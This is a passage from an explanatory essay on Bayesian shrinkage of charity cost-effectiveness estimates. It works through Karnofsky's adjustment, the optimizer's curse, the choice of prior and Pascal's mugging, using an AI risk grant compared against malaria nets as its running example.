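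Ord agreed that the error should grow with the estimate, but doubted that it should grow so quickly. He suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2, the adjusted value still rises and then falls, but it peaks at 1, for a claim of 2, instead of at 0.5. With the square root, the formula becomes X ÷ (X + 1), which never falls. It levels off just below 1, so a mugger gains almost nothing by exaggerating but isn't penalized for it. Karnofsky's conclusion that a larger claim can deserve less belief therefore depends on the error growing quickly enough with the estimate.

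Karnofsky also used the formula to criticise people who knew their estimates were too optimistic and multiplied them by 1%, 10% or 20%. A typical argument was that the expected value is still enormous even if the analysis is 99.99% likely to be wrong. That discount leaves 0.0001X, which still grows with X. When X is one million, the discount leaves 100, while Karnofsky's formula leaves about one millionth.

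The two methods agree when X is about 100, and for smaller claims the 99.99% discount is harsher than the Bayesian one. So Karnofsky objected less to the severity of such discounts than to people choosing them without considering how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is, or how far apart the two are.

As an example of the practice, he cited a paper of Ord's that assumed a 90% chance that its argument was flawed and found that the argument still mattered. Ord replied that his method was also Bayesian but used a prior that was neither normal nor log-normal. A fixed discount is legitimate if the chance that a claim is right doesn't depend on the claim's size, but that is hard to believe for a mugger who can name any number.

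### The AI risk grant after shrinkage

The errors in the AI risk grant are factors, so its adjustment uses logarithms. Suppose the donor's prior is centred on the $5,000 malaria benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The donor then expects about two-thirds of comparable grants to be between a third as good as the benchmark and three times as good. With the error of 1.5 orders, the weight on the estimate is

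w = 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.1

The estimate was 200 times the benchmark, or 2.3 orders of magnitude above it. Shrinking that to a tenth leaves 0.23 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 1.7. The grant now looks 1.7 times as good as malaria nets, at about $2,900 per life.

Dividing the original estimate by ten would have left it at 20 times the benchmark. Shrinkage also makes the result much less sensitive to the size of the original estimate. Salamon's 2009 estimate was 40,000 times the benchmark, and the same prior and error reduce it to 2.9 times.

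Because the error here is 1.5 orders of magnitude for every claim, the adjusted value keeps rising as the claim grows. It doubles each time someone adds three zeros, so a mugger could still persuade the donor by making a large enough claim. To prevent that, the donor has to assume that more extravagant claims are wrong by more orders of magnitude. That assumption seems reasonable for a claim of 10³⁰ lives, but much less obviously so for one of 400,000.

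The 1.7 is a median, which means that the donor thinks the grant is equally likely to be better or worse than that. The mean is higher, because errors upward add more lives than errors downward take away. If a grant is equally likely to be three times as good as the benchmark or a third as good, the middle of the range on a log scale is 1, but the average is 1.67. For a log-normal distribution,

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × variance)

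with the variance in squared orders of magnitude. After the adjustment, the variance is 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 0.25 + 1 ÷ 2.25) = 0.225, and the mean is 3.1 times the benchmark. This is the grant's robustness-adjusted expected value, and a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should use it.

Most of that 3.1 comes from the prior. The prior has a median of 1, but its spread gives it a mean of 1.9, so the donor already expected an unexamined grant of this kind to do almost twice as much good as malaria nets. The estimate raised that expectation by a factor of only 1.6. A donor who thinks this prior is too high could lower it until its mean equals the benchmark, which would give an adjusted median of 0.94 and a mean of 1.7.

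The choice between median and mean can change the decision. Suppose a well-studied health programme looks twice as good as the benchmark, with an error of only 0.1 orders of magnitude. Its estimate gets a weight of 0.96, which leaves a median of 1.9 and a mean of 2.0. The programme beats the AI risk grant on the median and loses on the mean. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, used medians in his worked example because distributions with very fat tails gave unrealistically high means. That choice is understandable, but a median isn't an expected value. It gives little weight to a small chance of doing enormous good, which is most of the case for an AI risk grant.

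The distribution describes what the donor's expected-value calculation might show after more information and better thinking. None of these figures describes the actual outcome, since the grant will almost certainly save nobody. Karnofsky complained that readers had confused expected values with outcomes. He compared the situation to a naive investor who makes 100 investments, several of which may bring enormous gains even if each has a negative expected value. For the same reason, he advised against shrinking the probabilities inside a model. The donor can leave the 5% risk of catastrophe unchanged and adjust the final figure.

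### Which research pays

More research would reduce the error and so increase the weight on the estimate. Removing all doubt about the probability of catastrophe would raise the weight from 0.10 to 0.11 and the median from 1.7 to 1.8 times the benchmark. Halving the error in the share of risk removed would raise the median to 2.1, and if the donor could also halve the error from factors the formula leaves out, it would be 3.8. Much of the public argument about AI is about the probability of catastrophe, but settling that would help the donor judge this grant less than reducing either of the other errors.

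These figures assume that the research leaves the estimate at 200 times the benchmark, but a donor who believes the prior should expect the estimate to fall. The donor also shouldn't expect research to raise the adjusted mean on average, because anyone who expected that should have raised it already.

Further research helps the donor only if it changes the decision. With the current figures, there is about a 31% chance that the grant is really worse than malaria nets. If the donor could learn the grant's true value first and choose accordingly, the expected number of lives saved would rise by about 4%. Assuming the malaria figure is accurate, the donor could therefore justify spending up to about $400,000 of the $10 million to find out.

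### The optimizer's curse

Donors usually compare several estimates and choose the highest, which gives them another reason to expect disappointment. Suppose two charities each save 100 lives, and an evaluator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120. Both estimates are unbiased. But the higher of the two is 120 in three cases out of four, so on average it is

0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110

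The donor expects 110 lives and gets 100. With three such charities, the highest estimate averages 115.

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their standard example, three options have the same true value and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This average disappointment is smaller when the true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be ranked first for being better. The original paper reported 0.22 for true values one standard deviation of error apart, but its simulation contained a mistake. The corrected figure is 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*).

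The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of options grows. With 30 equally good options, the best-looking one is overestimated by about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Suppose a donor looks at 30 AI risk grants, all exactly as good as malaria nets, and estimates each with an independent error of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The best-looking grant will typically seem about 1,000 times as good as nets. A search like that could easily produce the running example's figure of 200 even if none of the grants were better than nets.

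In practice the errors would be partly shared, which weakens the effect. If the donor uses the same 5% risk of catastrophe for every AI grant, a mistake in that figure raises or lowers all the grants' estimates together and can't change their order, though it can still put the whole group ahead of malaria nets.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the chosen option's estimate too optimistic, but the choice itself may be fine. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the donor has the same prior for every option, shrinking the estimates doesn't change their order. But when some are much noisier than others, the highest estimate often belongs to the wrong option.

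In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among 30 imaginary charities. The charities' true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half the charities were "grounded", with an error of 50 lives in their estimates, and half were "speculative", with an error of 200. A donor who took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. A donor who ignored all the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

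Smith and Winkler's remedy is the formula that Amodei derived for Karnofsky. In the simulation, it gives grounded charities a weight of 0.8 and speculative ones 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to tie. With that correction, the donor chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time and was right in about 75% of cases. This beat every uncorrected strategy, including the one that ignored speculative charities.

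A donor who has shrunk every estimate properly doesn't need to subtract anything more for having picked the highest, because shrinkage already corrects for the lucky errors that high estimates tend to contain. The simulation also assumed that the true effects of speculative charities vary no more than those of grounded ones. If their true effects were four times as spread out, their estimates would deserve the same weight of 0.8. Someone who thinks AI risk charities differ enormously in value could make that argument.

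### Where the numbers come from

Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" and accepted that it justified some of Karnofsky's scepticism. A reader replied that the choice of prior wasn't obvious.

Chris Smith developed that worry into a long critique in 2019, Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He had worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly as the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses. He argued that the correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of records of its past estimates and the actual results. Charities rarely have such records, and nobody has had the chance to collect them for a new cause.

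Chris Smith borrowed the phrase "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that replaces a hard problem with one that looks simple but requires something we don't have. For example, he tried to estimate the chance that someone will create a digital copy of a human brain in his lifetime. He first thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. He doubted that numbers produced this way belong in a formula with well-tested ones.

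Chris Smith was equally doubtful about Karnofsky's alternative, which was to let intuition supply the prior because writing it down would lose too much information. Smith replied that anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, even if they can't justify the drawing well. He argued that someone who can't draw one is using ordinary good judgement, and that calling this a Bayesian adjustment wrongly suggests there is a general method for critical thinking.

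Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a shrinkage method at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. Donors to AI risk charities don't have the kind of data that a company like Meta can use to test its corrections.

A donor can sometimes get part of the prior from the estimates themselves. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of a set of estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Suppose the estimates for a group of grants have a standard deviation of 1.6 orders of magnitude, and the donor thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The true values then have a standard deviation of √(1.6² − 1.5²), or about 0.56, and each estimate gets a weight of 0.12. If the errors actually have a standard deviation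 of 1.4, the weight is 0.23, nearly twice as much. The donor therefore has to know the size of the errors quite accurately to use this method, and nobody knows it that accurately for AI risk.

*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* describes an explicit Bayesian adjustment of GiveWell's estimates. It builds on a contest entry that gave a range for every input in GiveWell's model. The calculation is therefore feasible for global health, though many of the ranges are still judgements. GiveWell prefers to correct the inputs, which it calls the "most robust first line of defense" in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*.

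Chris Smith's objection is much stronger against the exact answer than against shrinking itself. A donor who refuses to choose a prior and uses the raw estimate is still giving it a weight of 1. Under the formula, that weight is right only if the estimate has no error or the prior is infinitely wide, and both are hard to defend for an AI risk grant. If the error is between 1 and 2 orders of magnitude, the prior used above shrinks the estimate of 200 to a median between 1.4 and 2.9. A wider prior would shrink it less. The donor can reasonably conclude that the grant isn't 200 times as good as malaria nets, but the inputs are too rough to show whether it is 1.7 times as good or only equally good.

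### Checking a claim from several angles

Among his suggestions, Chris Smith recommended looking at an opportunity through more than one model. Karnofsky had already used the shrinkage formula to argue for something similar, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011). Return to the case in which a rough estimate of X has an error of X. Suppose a donor gathers K estimates of the same charity, all equally rough, all independent and all equal to X. The error of their average is X ÷ √K, and the formula gives

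adjusted value = K × X ÷ (K + X²)

The adjusted value can't exceed 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four or 5 with a hundred. For a claimed value of 10, it is 0.1 with one estimate, 0.9 with ten and 5 with a hundred. When a donor has only a few rough estimates, finding another independent one raises the adjusted value more than finding a charity with a higher estimate. Once there are many, the size of the estimate matters more.

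Two independent estimates of the AI risk grant, each at 200 times the benchmark with an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, would raise its adjusted median from 1.7 to 2.6 times the benchmark. Four such estimates would raise it to 5.1 times.

Karnofsky thought that formal estimates of the same charity would rarely be independent, because the people making them tend to use the same data and the same simplifications. For example, ten people who each multiply a 5% risk by a guessed share of that risk have mostly repeated one estimate. If the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred estimates are together about as informative as two independent ones.

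Karnofsky therefore preferred to look for ways a charity's story could be false, and compared GiveWell's work to investigative journalism. Each check the charity passes is somewhat like another estimate, but carries less weight than a fully independent one. For the AI risk grant, the donor could ask whether AI developers have used the charity's earlier research, or whether another funder would pay for the work anyway. A mistake about the probability of catastrophe wouldn't affect either answer.

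He still thought donors needed a cost-effectiveness estimate. A charity whose estimate is too low isn't a good choice, however strong its evidence, and a very high estimate can mean there is more to gain from investigating further.

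## Choosing the prior, and whether it defeats AI risk charities

After shrinkage, the AI risk grant's median value was 1.7 times that of malaria nets. This result depends on the donor's prior, which was centred on nets with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Another donor could choose a different prior, which means picking a reference class (the group of options the grant belongs with), a width, and a shape, which determines how quickly very large values become rare. Karnofsky's critics mostly accepted the shrinkage formula and argued with him about these choices.

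### Comparable with what?

In GiveWell's 2011 post, Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity or the average altruistic expenditure. GiveWell didn't have figures for any of these averages.

For the AI risk grant, the choice of reference class mainly affects the centre of the prior. Suppose the donor uses all charities as the class and guesses that a typical one does a hundredth as much good per dollar as nets. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and the same estimate as before, the adjusted median is 0.21 times the benchmark and the mean is 1.3 times. If the donor centres the prior on nets instead, the median is 5.1 times the benchmark, or 24 times higher.

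A donor who thinks of the grant as research will want a wide prior, because a few research projects have done enormous good. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gave the example of the agronomist Norman Borlaug, whose team's work led to the Green Revolution in farming.

The donor could also look at other attempts to prevent disasters. In 2013 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, funded a long reply to Karnofsky that included an estimate of the cost per life saved by asteroid surveys. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any century is one in a million. If such an impact would kill everyone, and we round the population up to ten billion, ruling one out for a century saves 10,000 expected lives. The surveys cost about $100 million, or $10,000 per life.

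That is half as good as the malaria benchmark, counting only people now alive, and it gives some support to centring the prior near malaria nets. But it is only one case, and astronomers understood the problem well. The same author mentioned religious claims about the end times and attempts to intervene in nuclear arms races as earlier efforts that might have seemed enormously valuable. Including those would probably lower the prior's centre.

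### A prior from experience

Karnofsky's prior was sceptical, but he admitted that he could not usefully say what it was. He thought his brain drew on more reference classes than he could name and justify in writing.

The experience behind his prior was that the more GiveWell dug into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. In the comments on GiveWell's follow-up post, he added that philanthropy has some mechanisms for finding good opportunities, and that these, though imperfect, were enough to make him doubt any very large claim. He also thought that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which had worked out. He said his prior was therefore narrow enough to pull down a claim such as a 1% chance of saving the world.

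This last argument risks counting the same errors twice. If someone had a record of how such calculations turned out, it would already reflect the errors in them. A donor who used that record as a prior and then shrank the new estimate for its error would be correcting for those errors again.

Karnofsky rejected the idea that a donor who knows very little has a weak prior and can take rough estimates more or less literally. He thought even such a donor had useful information, because everyone has seen the results of some of their own actions. Brian Slesinsky, a reader, suggested instead an artificial prior based on an imaginary contest for charity of the year, in which each of the N entrants has a 1/N chance of winning. Karnofsky rejected this because it deliberately ignores what people know.

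The economist Robin Hanson distrusted intuitive adjustments because he thought people, especially on social questions, often build fudge factors into their calculations and adjust them until the answer agrees with their intuition. Karnofsky said he sympathised and hoped open discussion would keep his own intuitions in check. He also told Hanson that the Bayesian adjustment already requires stronger evidence for stranger claims and that no further penalty was warranted, though his 2014 post went further.

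Intuition may also make the prior too narrow. According to the bibliography in *distribution of cost effectiveness*, Caviola and colleagues found in 2020 that lay people think charities vary only a little in cost-effectiveness, while experts think they vary far more. The experts could also be wrong, since errors like the one in the deworming figure make cost-effectiveness seem to vary more than it does.

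### How widely do charities differ?

David Barry, a reader with no connection to GiveWell or Giving What We Can, tried to write down both groups' priors. He took $100 per life saved as the published estimate for charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed this figure lay in the top 5% of such charities. In a log-normal distribution, that puts it 1.65 standard deviations from the centre.

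Barry took Giving What We Can to believe that the middle 95% of charities span one order of magnitude. The standard deviation is then 0.25, and a typical charity saves a life for

10^(2 + 1.65 × 0.25) = $260.

The answer is $670 if the charities span two orders of magnitude, $1,700 if they span three, and $4,500 if they span four, which was how Barry interpreted GiveWell. He concluded that the prior was very important.

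Four days later, Barry wrote that he had missed a key point: the $100 is itself an estimate, so it needs shrinking too. If it has an error of one order of magnitude, the formula gives an adjusted cost of about $240 per life with the narrowest of his priors and $670 with the widest. The typical charity is worse under the widest prior, but the estimate also gets much more weight, so the two effects partly cancel. With an error of two orders of magnitude, about the size of the deworming mistake, the figures are $250 and $2,100.

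Karnofsky wasn't keen on the exercise because he couldn't see how to turn some of his reasons into a variance. For example, he preferred nets to deworming partly because deaths are easier to verify than illness. Barry thought it was still worth trying, because writing a model down can reveal a disagreement and roughly how much it matters.

In Barry's first calculation, a wider prior makes the typical charity worse, because he fixed the estimate's rank and let the centre move. In the running example the centre stays at the malaria benchmark, so a wider prior makes the grant look better:

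| Standard deviation of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Mean before the estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 390 | 14 | 280 |

All the values except the standard deviations are multiples of the benchmark. The last row looks absurd, because a donor with that prior expects an unexamined grant to be 390 times as good as nets on average, and an estimate of 200 lowers that expectation. Even when the prior's standard deviation is 1.0, much of the adjusted mean of 32 comes from the prior. If the donor lowers that prior until its mean equals the benchmark, as in the earlier check on the narrow prior, the adjusted mean is 5.1 and the median is 0.81.

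In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014), Brian Tomasik argued for a fairly narrow spread in the expected value of an extra dollar, as someone would judge it after years of study. He suspected that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within a field. If 95% of charities lie within a factor of 10 of the centre, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and for a factor of 100 it is about 1.0. So the two middle rows of the table roughly cover his range.

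His main reason was that charities have many side effects. Suppose charity A scores 1,000 on its main purpose and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is only about 147 times as good as B, rather than 1,000 times. People and ideas also move between causes. If 5% of the people one cause attracts move on to a better one, the first cause gets at least some of the credit.

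Tomasik also thought that promising causes attract other funders. For example, he guessed that AI safety had about $1 million a year in 2014, which made extra work look extremely valuable. But if the problem was real, he expected money and researchers to arrive anyway, so early work would be a tiny part of the total. By late 2017 he thought this prediction had largely come true. He acknowledged that bringing the topic into the mainstream might itself be the most valuable result of early work, so his argument lowers the estimated value of a typical early grant more clearly than that of an unusually influential one.

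*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) objects that side effects may multiply a charity's direct impact instead of adding to it. If total impact is direct impact D times a follow-on factor F, and the two are independent, then

E[D × F] = E[D] × E[F]

and a charity with 1,000 times the direct impact keeps its whole advantage, as long as both charities have the same expected F. Multiplying many independent factors also tends to produce a log-normal distribution, which is much more spread out than a sum. Tomasik's examples include both kinds of effect. Training staff who later leave adds something whether or not the charity's programme works, while a cured patient's later earnings depend on the cure.

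The MIRI-funded reply tries to estimate one side effect of saving lives in poor countries: economic growth might bring forward the settlement of space. Suppose a country of 100 million people brings it forward by a month. Each person then accounts for about a fortieth of a second. Even if each second of delay loses the 1.8 lives that end worldwide every second, this adds only about a twentieth of a life to each life saved. The month is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for this effect to close a 200-fold gap.

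### The shape of the tail

Karnofsky used normal distributions in his illustrations, and Shulman considered what a literally normal prior would imply. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value more than 4 standard deviations above the mean is one in tens of thousands, and at 7 standard deviations it is one in hundreds of billions. Vaccinating children in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Shulman argued that someone with a normal prior could not believe this on any evidence, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation. Such a person also could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did much more good than a typical project.

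He extended this to what he called the Charity Doomsday Argument. If humanity has a long future, some work to prevent extinction, such as tracking large asteroids, has been immensely valuable. A normal prior implies that no charity is immensely valuable. It follows that humanity has no long future, which is a strange conclusion to draw from an opinion about charities. If humans later colonised the galaxy, someone who held the prior would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that somebody was faking the evidence.

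Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior over lives saved, and said he had used one to keep the illustration simple. He defended a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of lives saved is normally distributed. Shulman thought the log-normal had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Ord objected that Pascal's mugging was not log-normal and that even health programmes fit a log-normal distribution only approximately. Some programmes do harm, which the distribution can't represent, and others save so much money that their cost per life approaches zero. He also thought its upper tail was too thin, citing smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution. Karnofsky replied that he was describing the expected value of an action, which can vary smoothly even if the outcome is all or nothing, so a log-normal was more reasonable for existential risk than Ord supposed. He added that most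 of his own argument didn't depend on the log-normal.

The usual alternative with a fatter tail is a power law. Under a power law with exponent α, the probability of a value above v is proportional to v^(−α). With α = 1.5, values 100 times as large are 1,000 times as rare.

To shrink an estimate x toward such a prior, let u be the natural logarithm of the true value and y the natural logarithm of x. The prior for u is proportional to exp(−αu), down to some lowest possible value. If the error in y is normal with variance σ², Bayes' rule gives a distribution for u proportional to

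exp[−αu − (y − u)² ÷ 2σ²]

Far above the lower bound, this is a normal distribution with mean y − ασ² and variance σ². Converting back from logarithms, the expected value is

x × exp[−(α − ½)σ²]

With α = 1.5 and σ = 1, the factor is 0.37, so a claim of a thousand and a claim of a million each keep 37% of their value. Under the log-normal prior in the running example, by contrast, a claim 1,000 times as large only doubles the adjusted value.

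The power law barely helps the AI risk grant. The table uses the grant's error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is 3.45 in natural logarithms. It compares a power law (α = 1.5) with the log-normal prior (standard deviation 0.5), both set so that an unexamined grant is on average as good as nets.

| Original estimate, as a multiple of the benchmark | Adjusted mean, log-normal prior | Adjusted mean, power-law prior |
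|---|---|---|
| 200 (the running example) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 40,000 (Salamon's 2009 figure) | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 billion | 7.9 | 7,600 |

The shape of the prior makes no difference for the $10 million grant, because the error is so large that it outweighs the evidence under either prior. The argument about tails matters when the claims are astronomical, such as when someone counts all future generations or a mugger can name any number.

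Global health data provide some evidence about the prior's shape. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* fits a power law to 93 published cost-effectiveness estimates and finds an exponent of about 1.11. But a log-normal distribution fits them equally well, and errors in the estimates make the tail look fatter than it is. In the post's simulations, the true exponent is about 1.15 if the estimates are typically off by 50%, and 1.8 if they are off by 100%. The average of a power law is about 10 times its minimum when the exponent is 1.11, but only 2.25 times when it is 1.8. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite.

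Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises. If it does, he expected his conclusions to hold for most distributions; otherwise he expected strange results, such as giving in to muggers. The power law in the table passes this test, but a billionfold claim still comes out at 7,600. As with the log-normal prior, only an error that grows with the claim would prevent this. If the error stays at 1, even Karnofsky's formula, X ÷ (X² + 1), becomes X ÷ 2, which rises without limit.

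Ron Noble, another reader, found the growing error unrealistic because it implies that the better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be one of the worst. Karnofsky answered that on a log scale a bad error means only that the charity does very little good. He added that if he had calculated that nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

### The reply that MIRI funded

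The 2013 reply argues that shrinkage can't turn existential risk charities from good ideas into bad ones unless the prior practically rules out their claims. Some of its arguments are much better than others.

The author first warned about double-counting. The formula treats an estimate as a raw measurement, so if the person who made it had already lowered it for seeming too good to be true, a donor who shrinks it again applies the same scepticism twice. This could easily happen with the 5% risk of catastrophe, since forecasters rely on priors of their own. The author considered double-counting a smaller issue than the choice of prior.

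The author also pointed to Karnofsky's illustration, which has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and an estimate of 10. The prior's density at 10 is about 10⁻²² of its density at the centre. If the estimate is precise, a value that far out should make the donor suspect the prior, as Yudkowsky had also said. The running example doesn't raise this doubt. Its prior and error have a combined standard deviation of 1.58 orders of magnitude, so an estimate at least 2.3 orders above the centre should turn up about 7% of the time.

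The reply then simplified the problem by assuming that the charity is worth either exactly what the estimate claims or nothing. Using Salamon's eight lives per dollar and aid at $1,000 per life, the author calculated that an AI risk charity is worse than aid only if the chance that the estimate is right is below about 1 in 10,000. Counting future generations would make this threshold far lower. The running example claims much less, so its threshold is 1 in 200. A sceptic must therefore be 99.5% sure that the estimate is wrong, which is a high level of confidence but not unheard of when the estimate is the product of two guesses.

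The two-value model leaves out the possibility that an estimate is partly right. Under the log-normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, the grant has a 69% chance of beating nets but only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of being at least as good as its estimate. The second figure does look overconfident. With a standard deviation of 1.0, it rises to about 1 in 36, and the adjusted median is still only 5.1. So a donor can discount the estimate heavily without being nearly certain that it is too high.

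The author doubted that experience could justify a very low prior. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can expect the first swan in the southern hemisphere to be white, but shouldn't put the chance of another colour at one in a million. Charities that try to prevent extinction may differ from the ones GiveWell had examined as much as southern swans differ from northern ones. The author accepted that a lack of earlier funding counts against AI risk charities, because somebody would probably have paid for such cheap ways of doing good already if they existed. But the author suggested that funders could have neglected the subject because it sounds absurd and crosses many academic fields.

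The author also argued that a few past failures are weak evidence. If each of several ambitious projects had a 10% chance of visible success, five failures in a row would happen 59% of the time. Fifty failures in a row would happen only 0.5% of the time, and a donor who began with even odds that such estimates were right would then be near the 1-in-200 threshold. Karnofsky said that the number of disappointments was high, but neither he nor the author counted them. Past failures are even weaker evidence against a grant estimated to have a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction, because fifty failures of such grants are almost certain even if the estimate is correct.

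The author tested how low a prior people really hold by imagining a coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. After dozens of heads in a row, most people would start to believe that humanity has such a future. This rules out a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would take more than 300 heads to overcome, but not a prior of one in a million, which would take only 20. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument against using a prior to ignore future generations, but it says little about whether a prior should count against a grant whose estimated value includes only people now alive.

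The author accepted a fast-falling prior for the sake of argument. Under a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 10 lives per $1 million, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, as good aid charities claim to, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The author pointed out that most of those million charities are obviously not contenders, and thought that narrowing them down to a hundred that include a real one would be more than enough. On these numbers, though, a random choice from that hundred has only about the same expected value as a reliably chosen aid charity, because the real contender is 100 times as good but has a 1% chance of being picked.

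The author gives the analogy of meeting someone you know in a foreign country. The odds against it may be billions to one, but you are soon sure who it is. However, people have tested their ability to recognise faces thousands of times, whereas nobody has ever tested their ability to recognise a charity that prevents extinction.

For still larger claims, the reply used Hanson's suggestion that most people can't decide the fate of a vast number of others. If each person decisively affects one life on average, then at most one person in N can decisively affect N lives, so the prior for a claim falls as fast as the claim grows. According to the reply, anyone who accepts this must explain why people today only seem to be living at a critical moment, perhaps because interstellar travel is impossible or because we live in a simulation. A donor who is 90% confident in Hanson's reasoning still has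 a 10% chance of facing the original problem.

The reply shows less about any actual charity than its author hoped. The author conceded several of the reasons, including that organisations tend to overestimate themselves and that extra money might do harm. A donor still has to investigate each charity.

### Planning for one's own errors

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a philosopher's dialogue, considers a donor who expects to misjudge tiny probabilities and decides in advance how to correct for it. Suppose a mugger is equally likely to have a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest, and the victim can't tell which. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so if the victim guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is worth about half what that guess implies.

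If the victim guesses 10⁻²⁰, however, the true average is about 5,000 times higher than the guess. A mugger who sets the reward to suit that guess is offering far too much, so the victim should accept. This is the same shrinkage as before, which moves an estimate up when it is below the average, though one of the characters calls it bizarre that the plan favours the mugger who looks less honest.

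Russell also tries a model where both the prior and the errors are normal on a log-odds scale, which is nearly the same as a log scale for tiny probabilities. The prior centres on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, and the error has a standard deviation of 3. He reports that the victim should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, but his stated inputs seem to imply that the estimate should rise to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². This is because the prior's upper tail dominates the average, which makes its mean about 4 × 10⁻¹².

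His more general conclusion still holds: if the error has a fixed size, a large enough offer overcomes any correction. This matches the running example. He applies it to donors who face no mugger and are choosing in good faith between malaria nets and something much more speculative. They may need to scale their estimates down, but how far depends on the kinds of mistakes they tend to make.

### What to ask of a stated prior

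Donors who state a prior should be able to say which options they compared and whether they included the failures. They should give the prior's mean as well as its median, since a prior with a median of 1 can have a mean of 390. Writing the prior down before seeing the estimate is the simplest protection against Hanson's fudge factors.

Shulman's objection suggests also testing whether the prior could ever allow us to accept a large claim that is true. Suppose a careful study finds that a grant is at least 200 times as good as nets, and that such studies wrongly report a result like this once in 10,000 times. Under the log-normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, the finding is about 50 times as likely to be false as true. With a standard deviation of 1.0, it is about 100 times as likely to be true as false.

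Enough evidence can still overcome the narrow prior. A second independent study with the same error rate would make the claim about 200 times as likely to be true as false. But if the claimed benefit were 40,000 times that of nets, even five such studies would leave the odds near 2 to 1. With the power law from the earlier table, two studies would give about the same odds. A donor who adopts the power law is therefore more open to a discovery on the scale of smallpox vaccination, but also more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. That donor needs some other way to refuse claims that nobody can check.

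## Weighing several perspectives: cluster thinking

A donor can refuse such claims by limiting how much an uncertain argument counts, whatever number it produces. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's 2014 post on two styles of reasoning. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each question in it and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several perspectives, note which option looks best from each, and weigh these conclusions against each other. A perspective can be a detailed model or a crude observation, such as that similar plans have usually gone badly.

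Karnofsky accepted that sandboxing, which limits how much an uncertain perspective can influence a decision, can have odd results. For example, a donor might give the view that one charity is better run as much weight as a shaky argument that the other charity's goal is 200 billion times as important.

### One set of facts, two decisions

Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually settle space.

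A sequence thinker starts with the cost of each vaccination and the amount by which it lowers a child's risk of death, which together give a number of lives saved per dollar. The sequence thinker halves this because costs may be understated and evidence overstated, and halves it again for doubts about the organisation. For the space charity, the starting figure is the improvement in the odds of settlement, times the value of settlement in lives, divided by the charity's budget. The sequence thinker cuts this by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccination charity, and by 95% because charities of that kind have a better track record. The fractions left are

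vaccination: 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4

space: 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1/8,000

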